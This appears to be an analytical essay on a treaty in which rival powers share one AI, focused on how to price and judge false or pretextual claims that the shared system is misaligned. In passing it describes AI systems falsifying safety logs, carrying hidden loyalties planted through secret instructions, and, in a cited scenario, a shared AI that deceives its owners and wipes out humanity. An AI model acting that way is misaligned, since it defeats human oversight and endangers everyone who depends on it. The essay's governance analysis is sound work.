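# False claims that a shared AI is misaligned, used to leave an agreement between rival powers

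## A shared AI, its fallback clause and the problem of false alarms

Countries that compete to build the most powerful AI could end the contest by building one system together, the joint successor, and retiring the systems each of them ran alone. The agreement to adopt the joint successor is called the settlement. A settlement needs a fallback clause in case the joint successor turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims other than those the parties agreed to give it. The clause sets out the steps the parties may then take. The most drastic is reactivation, in which a party restarts its own advanced AI.

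A party can misuse the clause to leave the settlement for reasons unrelated to safety. It may have come to think it would win a race, or a new government may dislike the terms its predecessor signed. Such a party can raise an alarm, a formal claim that the joint successor is misaligned, and leave on that basis. The other parties will have trouble refuting the claim because researchers have only imperfect methods for determining an AI system's actual goals. They also cannot safely abolish the clause or punish everyone who uses it, because a future alarm may be accurate.

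Nobody has made an agreement of this kind, and hardly anyone has written about false alarms under one. The closest material is AI research on jointly owned systems and hidden misalignment, the history of arms control, and simple models of when lying is advantageous. Each fits the problem only partly.

### Why rivals might share one AI

The case for a shared AI starts with the dangers of the alternatives. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that a race for military dominance through AI is dangerous even before anyone wins it. A country that sees itself falling behind has a reason to attack while it still can, because the loser might face annihilation in a later war.

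Mutual disarmament worked up to a point for nuclear weapons. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals. A country that gives up frontier AI models gets no such saving. It also loses their civilian benefits, because the models with military uses are the same ones that would speed up science and cure diseases. This is also a reason against a long pause, though a weaker one against a short pause, which only delays the benefits.

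Goldstein and Salib argue that sharing is possible because a model is computer code, which the leader can copy to the laggard at almost no cost, leaving neither country behind. But a promise to share is not credible on its own, because either country could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one. They therefore propose a joint laboratory that merges leading American and Chinese companies and draws in both governments' AI investment, so that it stays ahead of any rival project. The laboratory would produce one base model and tune it into two national versions, and the two countries would split the computing power for running them roughly equally.

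This only works while the joint lab is the best in the world. A government that doubts that it is will be tempted to keep its own project running alongside it. The settlement addresses this by having each party stand down all of its own advanced AI, which also makes each party far more dependent on the shared system than it would be on the joint lab.

An earlier and more abstract paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), considers two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI between them. Racing would leave each less time to make sure its own system was safe, so both have an incentive to design one together. But they must agree on whose wishes the machine should serve when their wishes conflict. If they can't, or if the bargaining is too complicated, they fall back on separate, competing machines. Critch proposes making the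 bargaining easier by working out which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one nation without being worse for the other.

Critch assumes in that paper that researchers have already found an adequate way to align a machine with a single party, and that both players know exactly which policy the machine will follow. These assumptions are sensible for a paper about bargaining, but neither is safe for a real joint successor. Developers train such systems rather than writing out their policy line by line, and training can produce aims that nobody chose. A misaligned successor would follow a different policy from the one the parties agreed on.

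In Critch's model, the two sides retreat to separate machines before the joint system exists, when talks break down and each still has its own capacity. Under a settlement, they would retreat later, after both had shut that capacity down and perhaps after the joint successor had taken over much of the economy and the armed forces.

A settlement requires countries to give up more than Goldstein and Salib's joint lab does. They write that peace requires giving up only a chance to rule the world, which may be nearly right for their lab. In a settlement, the leading country gives up its lead, the country behind gives up its chance to overtake, and both give up an independent system that could check the shared one or resist it if it went wrong. A government that signed without a fallback clause would be relying entirely on its engineers having got the alignment right the first time, and it would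 have a strong reason to hide a reserve system. A clause that allows an open, regulated retreat is meant to make a hidden reserve less necessary.

### Consensus-1

The best-known depiction of a joint successor is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. The story forks late in 2027 over whether OpenBrain keeps using a system that its researchers suspect is misaligned. In the ending where it does, both countries' most advanced systems are misaligned. The two governments then make peace by replacing them with a co-designed successor called Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both countries. It instead serves the aims of the AIs that designed it, and it later wipes out humanity.

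The scenario serves here as a test case for the rules of a settlement. It isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say that much of it is guesswork. Both governments are satisfied with the deal, and the system behaves well for as long as it needs to. Suppose that a few engineers in one country had noticed something wrong, and that the treaty attached ruinous penalties to any alarm not backed by conclusive proof. Their government would probably have kept quiet, so a rule strict enough to stop every dishonest alarm would also have protected Consensus-1.

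The other ending shows how hard it is to reach any agreement. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a pause, a merger of the two research programmes into one international project, and a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both countries are already working on technical ways to enforce an agreement. The two sides choose none of these options, because neither wants to look as if it is giving in and neither is convinced the technology can guarantee the other side's honesty.

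### Where the talks stand

Actual diplomacy between the United States and China is far from any of these options. After President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. In July, Sheehan (2026) judged in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding, enforceable agreements were probably out of reach for now. He recommended that each country reduce the risks for its own reasons and tell the other something about how it does so.

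The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to the United States that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Both remarks appear in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

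The incident channel is the closest existing thing to a procedure for raising an alarm. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that a week after Bessent's speech, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A fallback clause is almost entirely about what happens after an alert, so that difficult question remains unsettled even for this much smaller arrangement.

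Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said the competition for supremacy would continue. The US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that week. The next meeting is due in mid-December in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As of early December 2026, there is a dialogue, a planned hotline and a shared principle about military command, but nobody is negotiating over a joint system.

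Suspicion of pretext nevertheless already exists. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers read as a list of Beijing's conditions. The first was that the two sides distinguish a "genuine security threat" from what is "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned against expecting a treaty from the talks, took the demand seriously. It urged the two governments to agree on a narrow definition of a genuine security threat, but conceded that there would always be ways to refuse to agree on one.

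### Two forms of misalignment

A system with one owner is misaligned if it does not do what that owner wants. A system with several owners can go wrong in two quite different ways.

The joint successor may be misaligned against all the parties, as Consensus-1 is. In that case it pursues aims that none of them gave it, and they all lose if it succeeds. They would therefore all be better off knowing that it is misaligned, though, as discussed below, they may still not want to know.

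A shared AI may also be misaligned through a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to favour one party over the others. In a scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues describe, a few executives and security staff at a single company insert hidden instructions into the document that governs the AI's behaviour, and the AI works for them while still professing obedience to the company and the government. A state with people on a joint design team could try the same thing. A secret loyalty might also arise without anyone planning it, for instance if one country supplied most of the training data and the people who rated the system's answers.

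Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that a method for detecting misaligned thoughts would also detect hidden loyalties. If that is right, investigators could look for both with much the same tools. But the two charges differ politically, because accusing an AI of secret loyalty also accuses the party that benefits, and that party will deny it whether it is guilty or not. This makes the charge attractive to a liar, who can use it to explain why the other side disagrees.

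An uneven result is also weak evidence of disloyalty, because a joint AI working exactly as agreed may gradually give one owner's interests more weight. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed this for owners who start out with different beliefs.

### True, false and pretextual claims

A false alarm can be wrong about the AI, or it can be dishonest about why the claimant (the party that raises it) is speaking up. Either can happen without the other, though people tend to speak of false alarms as if they were all of one kind. A sincere alarm is one that the claimant raises because it believes the system may be misaligned. A pretextual claim is one that it raises to obtain an exit it wants for other reasons. In both cases, the allegation may be true or untrue. Some claims have mixed motives and fall between the two. Here is an invented example of each combination.

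| Why the claimant raises the alarm | The joint successor is misaligned | The joint successor is sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It believes the system may be misaligned | Engineers catch the system falsifying its safety logs. Their government reports this at once, although it was happy with the settlement. | Engineers mistake an ordinary software fault for deliberate concealment. Their government reports it in good faith. |
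| It believes this to some degree, and it also wants to leave | Engineers find suspicious gaps in the logs. The government is unsure what they mean, and its regret over the terms tips the decision. The gaps turn out to be sabotage by the system. | The same gaps, the same doubts and the same regret, but the gaps turn out to come from a failing disk. |
| It wants to leave for other reasons | A new government wants its own AI back. It searches the archive for a defect its predecessor had ignored and finds one that is real and serious. | A new government wants its own AI back. It has its engineers forge the logs. |

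Only the claim based on forged logs is fully a lie. The claim based on the software fault is an honest mistake, and punishing it like a forgery would discourage governments from reporting their doubts. The forgotten defect is the most awkward case. The claimant doesn't care about safety and opened the archive only because it was unhappy with the settlement, but the defect is real and the other parties need to know about it.

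A rough test for pretext is whether the claimant would have raised the same alarm on the same evidence if leaving had offered it no advantage. For the claims in the middle row, there may be no clear answer, even for someone who could read every cabinet paper, because people within a government can have different motives. Its safety agency may be sincerely frightened while its defence ministry sees an opportunity, and the head of government may listen to both.

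Such mixtures are common in ordinary politics. When Bessent returned from Shenzhen, AsiaOne reported, he argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This security claim also favours his own side in the competition, but it could still be true. The Chinese demand to separate genuine threats from mere competition is difficult to meet for the same reason, because a threat may be genuine even when the country pointing to it is also competing.

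An inquiry into the claimant's motives therefore cannot settle whether the AI is misaligned. Evidence that the claimant wanted to leave the agreement is a good reason to examine the logs it has presented more closely and to ask for the originals, but it does not show that the AI is aligned.

### The two errors

Whoever has to respond to an alarm can err by letting a party that lied leave the agreement or by silencing a party that was right.

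If a government lies its way out of the agreement, it restarts its own AI, perhaps after months of secret preparation, while the others are still running the joint successor and have little of their own to restart. The race resumes with one side ahead, which restores the incentive for a preventive attack that Goldstein and Salib describe. The clause can also do harm before anyone invokes it. If governments expect it to give them an easy way out, they will not truly stand down their own systems, and the settlement will have little substance from the start.

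If the other parties silence one that was right, a misaligned system stays in charge. If the system is secretly loyal to one party, that party gradually gains the dominance that the settlement was supposed to rule out. If it is misaligned against everyone, the outcome is Consensus-1. This second outcome is probably the worst on the list because nobody can undo it, whereas countries that fall back into a race might still negotiate again. That is a reason to lean toward hearing alarms, but not to grant every claimant everything it asks for, since a renewed race could itself end in war or in a hastily built system that is misaligned.

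As long as the evidence is imperfect, the parties cannot eliminate both errors. If they demand more proof before anyone may leave, fewer parties will leave on false claims, but more true alarms will be rejected. Demanding less proof has the opposite effect. Better evidence would reduce both errors, and so might a response that stops short of fully releasing a party from the agreement.

Like the claimant, the parties that reject an alarm have interests of their own. A party that benefits from a secret loyalty in the AI has a strong reason to call a true alarm a pretext. Even where the misalignment threatens everyone, a party that is content with the shared AI may prefer not to believe the alarm, because accepting it would mean losing the system's benefits and paying to rebuild its own capacity, possibly from a worse starting position than the claimant's.

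Kokotajlo and colleagues include an episode of this kind. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned in the same way an American one was, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. Hundreds of experts claim to have a quick fix, and the leadership gives in to wishful thinking and picks one that everyone present thinks is likely to work. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that alignment is not yet a settled science, so at least one expert can be found to call almost any approach safe. A government that wanted to dismiss an alarm about a joint successor could therefore find a supportive expert as easily as a government that wanted to invent an alarm.

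## When a false alarm pays, and what price would deter it

Since expert support is so easy to find, something else has to discourage a government from inventing an alarm. Whether it lies depends mostly on two amounts. The exit gain is what a party would gain by leaving the settlement if the joint successor were aligned. The price of an alarm is everything the claimant gives up by raising one, whatever the verdict. A false alarm benefits the claimant when the exit gain is larger than the price. The parties can try to prevent this by increasing the price, but honest claimants would then face the higher price too.

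### What makes leaving attractive

The most dangerous source of an exit gain is a private breakthrough. Suppose researchers in one country discover a much cheaper way to train powerful AI. Under the settlement, their government would have to share the discovery or not use it. If it left the settlement, it could build a system that nobody else can match. Patell and Guest (2026) discuss in *Demonstrating Restraint* how a small lead could compound into a large one. Some writers expect the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that this is possible, partly because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a bearable level. But a government will decide whether to leave based on its own view of its prospects, which may be wrong.

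Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that an AI lead would be militarily decisive only under two conditions. The new system would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own projects. It would also have to undermine other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Suddenness is less necessary under a settlement, because the rivals have stopped running their own AI and even gradual progress could open a wide gap before they had any running again.

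For the same reason, a party can have an exit gain without any breakthrough if it can rebuild faster than its rival. Perhaps it has kept its engineers together on related work, or has more chip factories on its own soil. If it needs six months to restart and its rival needs two years, it would have no competitor for eighteen months.

Politics can also produce an exit gain. A new government may care more about independence than its predecessor did, or a party may be disappointed with the terms because the joint successor has served it less well than it expected. Critch and Russell showed that a joint AI can come to favour one owner while working exactly as agreed, so there is reason to expect some disappointment even if everyone is honest.

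A party must weigh these gains against the loss of the joint successor's services, which hurts more the more its hospitals, factories and power grids depend on them. The net gain from leaving should therefore shrink over the years as that dependence grows, unless the party is quietly preparing substitutes.

A party that leaves may also face the kind of preventive attack that Goldstein and Salib describe. Katzke and Futerman suggest that rivals might strike its data centres and chip plants, hoping to keep the war limited. They argue that a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, if it can keep the project secret, or if the rivals think they can win. A party that leaves a settlement can't count on ignorance or secrecy, because its rivals signed the agreement knowing the stakes, and its alarm is a sign that a restart may be coming. They may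 still think they can win, but probably only if they can rebuild about as fast, in which case the party had less to gain by leaving.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that an AI able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would threaten the state that built it too, if that state lost control of it, and that racing makes losing control more likely. An ambitious government might overlook this risk. A party that leaves a sound joint successor to race with its own system gives up a safe AI for one that may not be safe.

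A false alarm could also damage a government's reputation, since other countries would hesitate to sign anything with a government they thought had lied to leave a treaty. But Patell and Guest note that states usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, and a state with an overwhelming advantage in AI might no longer need those dealings. Concern for reputation is therefore likely to be weakest as a deterrent when a party has the most to gain from leaving.

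### Why a promise not to exploit a lead is hard to believe

A party with a breakthrough could promise not to use it against the others. If the others believed the promise, they could let the party leave without much fear. Patell and Guest, who study how the United States might reassure its rivals with such promises, give two reasons why the others probably wouldn't believe it.

One, which they call the power shift problem, is that the promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A fine that looks enormous today may look trivial to a state whose economy has multiplied through AI, and good behaviour under today's constraints reveals little about how the state would behave without them. The other, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. The ministers who made the promise may find domination more tempting once it is within reach, or they may lose office, and even a sincere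 government may be unable to bind its successors.

Political scientists call this kind of difficulty a commitment problem. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2017) found that it sharply increased conflict in laboratory bargaining. Quek's MIT thesis, *Rationalist causes of war*, describes a game of this type, played by 64 students, in which two players bargained over ten points. If they fought at once, each would take five. If they waited, one player would become stronger and would take seven points in a fight, leaving the other three. Each player also lost two points by fighting. The player about to become stronger could offer a fair split at first but change the demand later, so the other had a reason to fight while the odds were still even. War broke out in 75% of these games. The rate fell to 22% in another version, where a third player could attack the two fighters once they had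 weakened each other and take whatever they had won.

How often students fight when playing for a few dollars is a poor guide to how often governments would, but the same reasoning applies to a settlement. If a party claims the shared AI is misaligned, leaves, and restarts its own, the remaining parties have good reason to distrust its assurances about that AI and to act before it is ready. They would do better to discourage the false alarm in the first place.

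### A model of the decision to raise an alarm

A small model shows how high a price would have to be to deter false alarms, and how it would affect honest claimants. Its numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose a party gets S = 100 from staying with an aligned joint successor, loses L = 200 from staying with a misaligned one, and gets X = 115 from leaving. Its exit gain is then G = X − S = 15. The party assigns probability p to the successor being misaligned.

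If it stays, it can expect (1 − p) × 100 − p × 200, which comes to 100 − 300p. If it raises an alarm of price c and leaves, it gets 115 − c. It is therefore better off raising the alarm when 115 − c is greater than 100 − 300p, or in general when

p > (c − G) / (S + L).

With these numbers, the party raises an alarm only if it thinks the probability of misalignment is above (c − 15) / 300, where c is the price of an alarm. If alarms are free, the party leaves even when it is certain that the AI is sound, because it gains 15 by leaving. Any price above 15 prevents that. At a price of 30, the party raises an alarm only if it thinks misalignment is more than 5% likely, and at a price of 75, the threshold rises to 20%.

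If a breakthrough could raise a party's exit gain to 60, the price must exceed 60 to deter a completely dishonest alarm from that party. But a party whose exit gain is still 15 faces the same price, and at 60 it stays silent about any risk below 15%. The table gives the probability above which a party would raise an alarm at various prices. It includes a contented party, which would lose 30 by leaving a sound system and so has an exit gain of −30.

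| Price of an alarm | Contented party (G = −30) | Ordinary party (G = 15) | Party with a breakthrough (G = 60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 20% | 5% | Raises one even if certain the AI is sound |
| 60 | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| 75 | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| 120 | 50% | 35% | 20% |

A price on alarms therefore sets an unstated standard of proof. Even if the fallback clause allows an alarm on any reasonable suspicion, the ordinary party will not report a 15% suspicion when the price is 75, so nobody else will learn of it.

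A uniform price is also unfair. A court is supposed to require the same strength of evidence from everyone, but under a uniform price the party that most wants to leave needs the least evidence before it speaks, and the contented party needs the most. Yet a warning from the contented party would be the most believable, since it loses by leaving. The parties could in principle charge each government according to what it would gain by leaving, but they can't observe a secret breakthrough that raises that gain. They would have to set the price for the largest gain they feared, which would hold every other party to a higher standard.

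The model leaves out how an alarm affects everyone else. A claimant that considers only its own interests ignores both the harm a true alarm would spare the other parties and the harm a false one would do them. If misalignment would be far worse than a renewed race, ignoring the benefit of true alarms is the more serious problem, and parties will raise alarms too rarely even at prices that seem moderate.

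A more important simplification is that the model assumes a country escapes the harm by leaving, so leaving is worth 115 whether or not the joint successor is misaligned. This is plausible if the system is mildly disloyal and the claimant can stop depending on it. It is much less plausible for something like Consensus-1, because a hostile AI that still ran the other parties' economies and armies would also threaten the country that had left.

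Suppose instead that leaving a misaligned system is worth −100, because the leaver escapes only part of the harm. An honest claimant then gains less by leaving, so it must be more confident before raising an alarm is worth the same price. The condition for raising an alarm becomes p > (c − 15) / 85. At a price of 30, the party needs a probability of about 18% rather than 5%, and at a price of 75 it needs about 71% rather than 20%.

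In the extreme case, leaving gives no protection, and the party loses 200 if the system is misaligned, whether it leaves or stays. The only benefit of leaving is then the exit gain, which the party collects only if the system is sound. At any price above 15, nobody with these payoffs raises an alarm, however frightened they are. At a price of 10, only parties at least two-thirds sure that nothing is wrong raise one. An honest claimant in this position needs the alarm to get the joint successor stopped or repaired for everyone. A right to leave is of little use to an honest claimant, but it is what a liar wants. This is a reason to design the remedy so that it reduces the exit gain, instead of relying on the price alone.

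### Costs paid at once and costs paid only on backing down

The other parties can also learn something from a government's willingness to pay. The theory of costly signals began with Michael Spence's 1973 paper on job markets. Employers can't directly see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. Spence assumed that education adds nothing to productivity. A degree is still informative if able people find it easier to get, because less able people will then decide it isn't worth the effort. A signal works this way only if sending it costs less or is more worthwhile for an honest sender than for a dishonest one, so a high cost alone is not enough.

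James Fearon applied the idea to threats between states in 1997, distinguishing between sinking costs and tying hands. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) extends this distinction. A state sinks costs when it pays now for something that does not alter the choice it will face later. It ties its hands when it pays nothing now but will suffer if it backs down, for instance after its leader has made a public vow. Quek notes that the two differ in when the state bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does next, so two other combinations are possible. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, fall due in the future whatever the state does. Reducible costs are paid now, but the state can recover them by doing what it said it would do.

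Several ways of pricing an alarm fit into this scheme, and they differ in how well they would separate honest claimants from liars.

A deposit that the claimant never gets back is a sunk cost. Paying it shows that the claimant valued leaving at least that much, but not why. Patell and Guest explain that sunk costs work poorly when a decisive advantage may be at stake, because a state that intends to exploit its lead gains more from appearing harmless than a state that doesn't, so it will pay at least as much. Similarly, a deposit can deter an honest alarm without deterring a false one. A government with a breakthrough worth 60 will pay a deposit of 50, while one with an exit gain of 15 and an honest 10% suspicion won't, because it expects to gain only 45 by leaving.

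Computing hardware would be a better deposit than money, because a party that expects AI to make it rich won't miss the money later. A claimant about to restart its own AI would feel the loss of hardware immediately, but so would an honest claimant that needed the hardware to protect itself.

Forfeited benefits are closer to the kind of signal Spence described. Suppose that a claimant loses the use of the joint successor on the day it raises an alarm, while the inquiry is still going on. A liar gives up something it knows to be valuable, while a government that sincerely believes the system is as likely as not to be misaligned gives up something it would rather not use. In the model, staying is worth 100 to the liar and −50 to that government. But a government with a 10% suspicion still values staying at 70, so this measure penalizes weak suspicions more than strong ones.

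A claimant could also open its own facilities to inspectors. An honest government would give up some secrecy, and it may have military sites that it would rather not show. A government that has been secretly rebuilding its AI would risk much more, because the inspectors may find the evidence. Inspection is therefore a good test for secret preparation, but it wouldn't expose a new government that dislikes the terms and hasn't started rebuilding, since its data centres really are empty. It is also hard to prove that data centres are empty. Patell and Guest say that ruling out hidden AI systems might require invasive measures, such as tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country.

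Finally, a head of government can stake a reputation on the claim by making it in public. If the allegation is shown to be false, the government is embarrassed at home and abroad. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, especially if the country appeared to benefit, and voters elsewhere may be no different. Disputes about AI are also unlikely to end with the claim clearly refuted, so the embarrassment may never come. Making the claim in public can also do some harm, because a government whose engineers later trace the suspicious logs to a failing disk will find it harder to admit the mistake if its leader has told the nation that the joint successor is misaligned.

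### Whether observers believe costly signals

The theory assumes that observers draw the right conclusion when they see someone pay. Experiments on military threats give only partial support for this.

In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online for four experiments, one for each kind of cost. All of them read about a Country X that threatens war unless a Country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. Quek varied the cost of the threat between 0, 2 and 10 on a scale that ran from costless to extremely costly, and the participants then rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 to 6. These are the average ratings:

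| Kind of cost | Costless | Low cost | High cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid at once and lost (sunk) | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Due only if X does not carry out the threat (tied hands) | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Paid over time, whatever X does (instalment) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Paid at once, returned if X carries out the threat (reducible) | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs and tied hands, a high cost made threats more credible, but a low one did not. The results for instalments were weak, with no significant difference in credibility between a free threat and an expensive one. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both the low and high levels. If alarms work similarly, a modest non-refundable fee would discourage some honest claimants without making the rest more believable.

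These numbers call for caution. In the costless condition, X pays nothing in any of the four experiments, yet the average rating ranges from 3.11 to 4.45. That 1.34-point gap, apparently due to wording alone, is larger than most of the effects of cost. The reducible cost also differs from a refundable deposit on an alarm. X recovers its money by choosing to go to war, whereas a claimant would recover its deposit only if somebody else upheld the alarm.

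Quek had earlier found that people may not respond to sunk costs at all. In Quek (2016), *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, senders with high resolve were more likely to pay, but receivers didn't give way as the senders expected. Quek's thesis describes two such games, one with 339 Americans online and one with the 64 MIT students. The computer secretly made each sender either a fighter, who would always carry out the threat, or a bluffer, who never would. Senders could send the threat for free or pay two points to send it. A bluffer always did worse by paying, so receivers should have concluded that a paid threat came from a fighter.

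In the online game, 30% of fighters paid, compared with 11% of bluffers. In the laboratory, the figures were 49% and 10%, so in both settings payment was evidence that the sender was a fighter. Online, 74% of paid threats came from fighters, and a receiver who knew this would have earned more by giving way to paid threats. Yet receivers were not significantly more likely to give way to a paid threat than to a free one. In a separate survey of 635 people, Quek described a country that had mobilised its troops in a territorial dispute. Telling people that this was "very costly" rather than "not very costly" made no significant difference to how credible they found the country's threat.

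Politicians appear to judge signals of resolve much as the public does. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. Sinking costs and tying hands both affected how resolute the politicians thought a country was, as they did for the public, though leaders varied in how they read the signals. Kertzer (2019), in *Resolve in international politics*, describes the politicians' assessments as strikingly similar to the public's. He reports that the sample included 89 current and former members, 64% of whom had served on the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee. This is probably the most relevant sample available, since people like these would have to decide how to interpret an alarm.

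The evidence about reassurance is less encouraging. *Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) tested reactions to costly signals around the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in two surveys of the American public. The signals mostly moved people who had needed reassurance least, so opinions polarised. The governments judging an alarm would be former rivals with strong views about each other, and they might well split in the same way, with the claimant's friends taking its willingness to pay the price as proof of sincerity and its opponents taking it as proof of how badly the claimant wanted to leave.

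Observers can also trust a signal too much when it was hard to send. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) reports an experiment in which people trusted a promise more often when it had taken the sender more effort to make, but the senders of these promises were not significantly more trustworthy. A liar who accepts a visible loss to leave the agreement might therefore also gain undeserved credibility.

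All of this concerns threats and promises, which are about what the sender will do. A government that raises an alarm is also making a claim about the AI, and that claim can be wrong even if the government is sincere and gives up a great deal to make it.

### What trade agreements do

Trade agreements have long contained escape clauses, which let a government temporarily suspend its commitments when imports cause it serious trouble. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Rosendorff and Milner explain why using these clauses has to cost something. Governments agree to cut tariffs without knowing what pressure they will face at home later. Without an escape clause, a government under severe pressure may abandon the agreement. But if using the clause costs nothing, governments will claim an emergency whenever it suits them, and the promise to cut tariffs will mean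 little. The cost should be high enough that a government uses the clause only under severe pressure and then returns to complying, but not so high that the clause becomes useless. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that restricted imports in this way was expected to compensate its partners or accept equivalent retaliation.

The main lesson for a settlement is that a fallback clause would probably not last if using it were free or too expensive. The problem is easier to solve in trade, partly because a government's willingness to pay reveals nearly everything the others need to know. If it would rather compensate its partners than face its steelworkers, the pressure on it is evidently strong, and nobody has to investigate whether the steelworkers are right to be angry. When a government pays to raise an alarm about an AI, the others learn how much it wants to leave,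 but not whether the system is misaligned.

The other difference is that a trade escape is temporary. The government expects to deal with the same partners next year, so it has a reason to pay what it owes. A party that restarts its own AI may never return to the agreement, and if it gains a decisive lead, nobody will be able to collect from it. The claimant would therefore have to pay most of the price before reactivation begins.

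### Rich parties, high stakes and weak warnings

A fine that would cripple a small economy might mean very little to a large one. If both parties have an exit gain of 15, and a fixed fine is worth 30 to the poorer party but only 10 to the richer one, it deters only the poorer party. The parties could reduce this problem by scaling the fine to the size of each economy, or by charging it in something that matters equally to all of them, such as a share of their computing power. They are unlikely to get the proportions exactly right, but rough scaling would be much better than a flat fine.

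A harder objection to answer is that no price can matter when survival is at stake. If a government thinks that leaving will let it dominate its rivals for good, its exit gain might be 900 rather than 60, and the price would have to exceed 900 to deter it. In the original model, a party is only 300 worse off if it stays with a misaligned system rather than a sound one, so a price that high would also stop honest alarms. An ordinary party would never pay it, even if it was certain that the AI was misaligned.

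The objection is weaker if misalignment is also far more harmful than the model assumes. If that harm, L, is 10,000 and the price is 900, the ordinary party speaks up once its suspicion passes about 9%. The result depends on the size of the largest exit gain relative to the harm of misalignment. Katzke and Futerman's argument suggests that the two may grow together, since an AI powerful enough to give one state dominance is powerful enough to destroy its makers. That would make high prices more tolerable than they first appear, provided that leaving or raising the alarm averts the harm. But a state can only pay what it has, and it may have nothing worth 900 that the others could collect.

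A price on alarms also deters weak but true warnings. Early evidence of misalignment will often be ambiguous, perhaps a few odd log entries that justify a 10% suspicion. That is far too much risk to ignore in a system that runs much of the world, but at a price of 75 an ordinary party will keep quiet about it. Its officials might even stop looking, because they would have little use for evidence too weak to justify the price. This seems to be the most serious drawback of pricing alarms. The best way to limit it is probably to set a low price for a first alarm that brings an investigation but no right to restart one's own AI. A liar who only wants to leave would gain little from raising such an alarm, and a government with an honest 10% suspicion could still report it.

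### Refunds for alarms later upheld

The parties could also refund the price to claimants who turn out to be right. *Content, cost and context in signaling systems* describes how honest communication can survive when dishonest signals are costly enough, even if honest ones are not. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly allows for making a state pay if it abuses its right to demand an inspection.

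Suppose the claimant pays a deposit of 75 and gets it back if an infallible inquiry finds the system misaligned. A party that is certain the AI is sound still expects to lose all 75, so the deposit deters it as much as before. An ordinary party now raises an alarm when its suspicion passes 16%, compared with 20% without the refund. The improvement is surprisingly small because a government that thinks misalignment is 10% likely also thinks it has a 90% chance of losing its deposit.

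Real inquiries will make mistakes, which further reduces the benefit of a refund. If an inquiry upholds only half of true alarms and wrongly upholds a fifth of false ones, a liar expects to lose 60 of the 75, just enough to cancel the exit gain from the breakthrough. The ordinary party then speaks up when it thinks the chance of misalignment is at least about 14%. A non-refundable price of 60 would deter the same liar and raise that threshold only to 15%, so the refund makes almost no difference.

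A reward would do more. If the infallible inquiry paid the claimant a further 300 for a true alarm, the ordinary party's threshold would drop to about 9%, and a liar would still lose the whole deposit. This is partly fair, because a true alarm protects everyone and the claimant should not have to bear the cost alone. But a large reward would give parties a motive to plant a fault in the joint successor and then report it. The parties that had to pay the reward would also have a reason to vote against the alarm. A neutral institution should therefore hold the money from the beginning, and the parties that judge the claim should not share in forfeited deposits.

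A more generous rule would return the deposit unless the inquiry found that the claimant had forged its evidence. This would protect a government that mistook a software fault for deliberate concealment, but also a new government that searched the archives for any defect it could use. A system as large as a joint successor will nearly always contain something odd, so a party that wanted to leave would not need to forge anything.

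## Treaty clauses that let each party judge its own reasons for leaving

Most arms-control treaties let a party leave over any development connected with the treaty that the party itself judges serious enough. Under an agreement with such a clause, a government with a private breakthrough could leave without mentioning misalignment. It would have to find or invent a fault in the joint successor only if the agreement required one as grounds for leaving.

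### The supreme-interests clause

The usual wording lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". This wording appears in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles. It also appears in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and in the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons.

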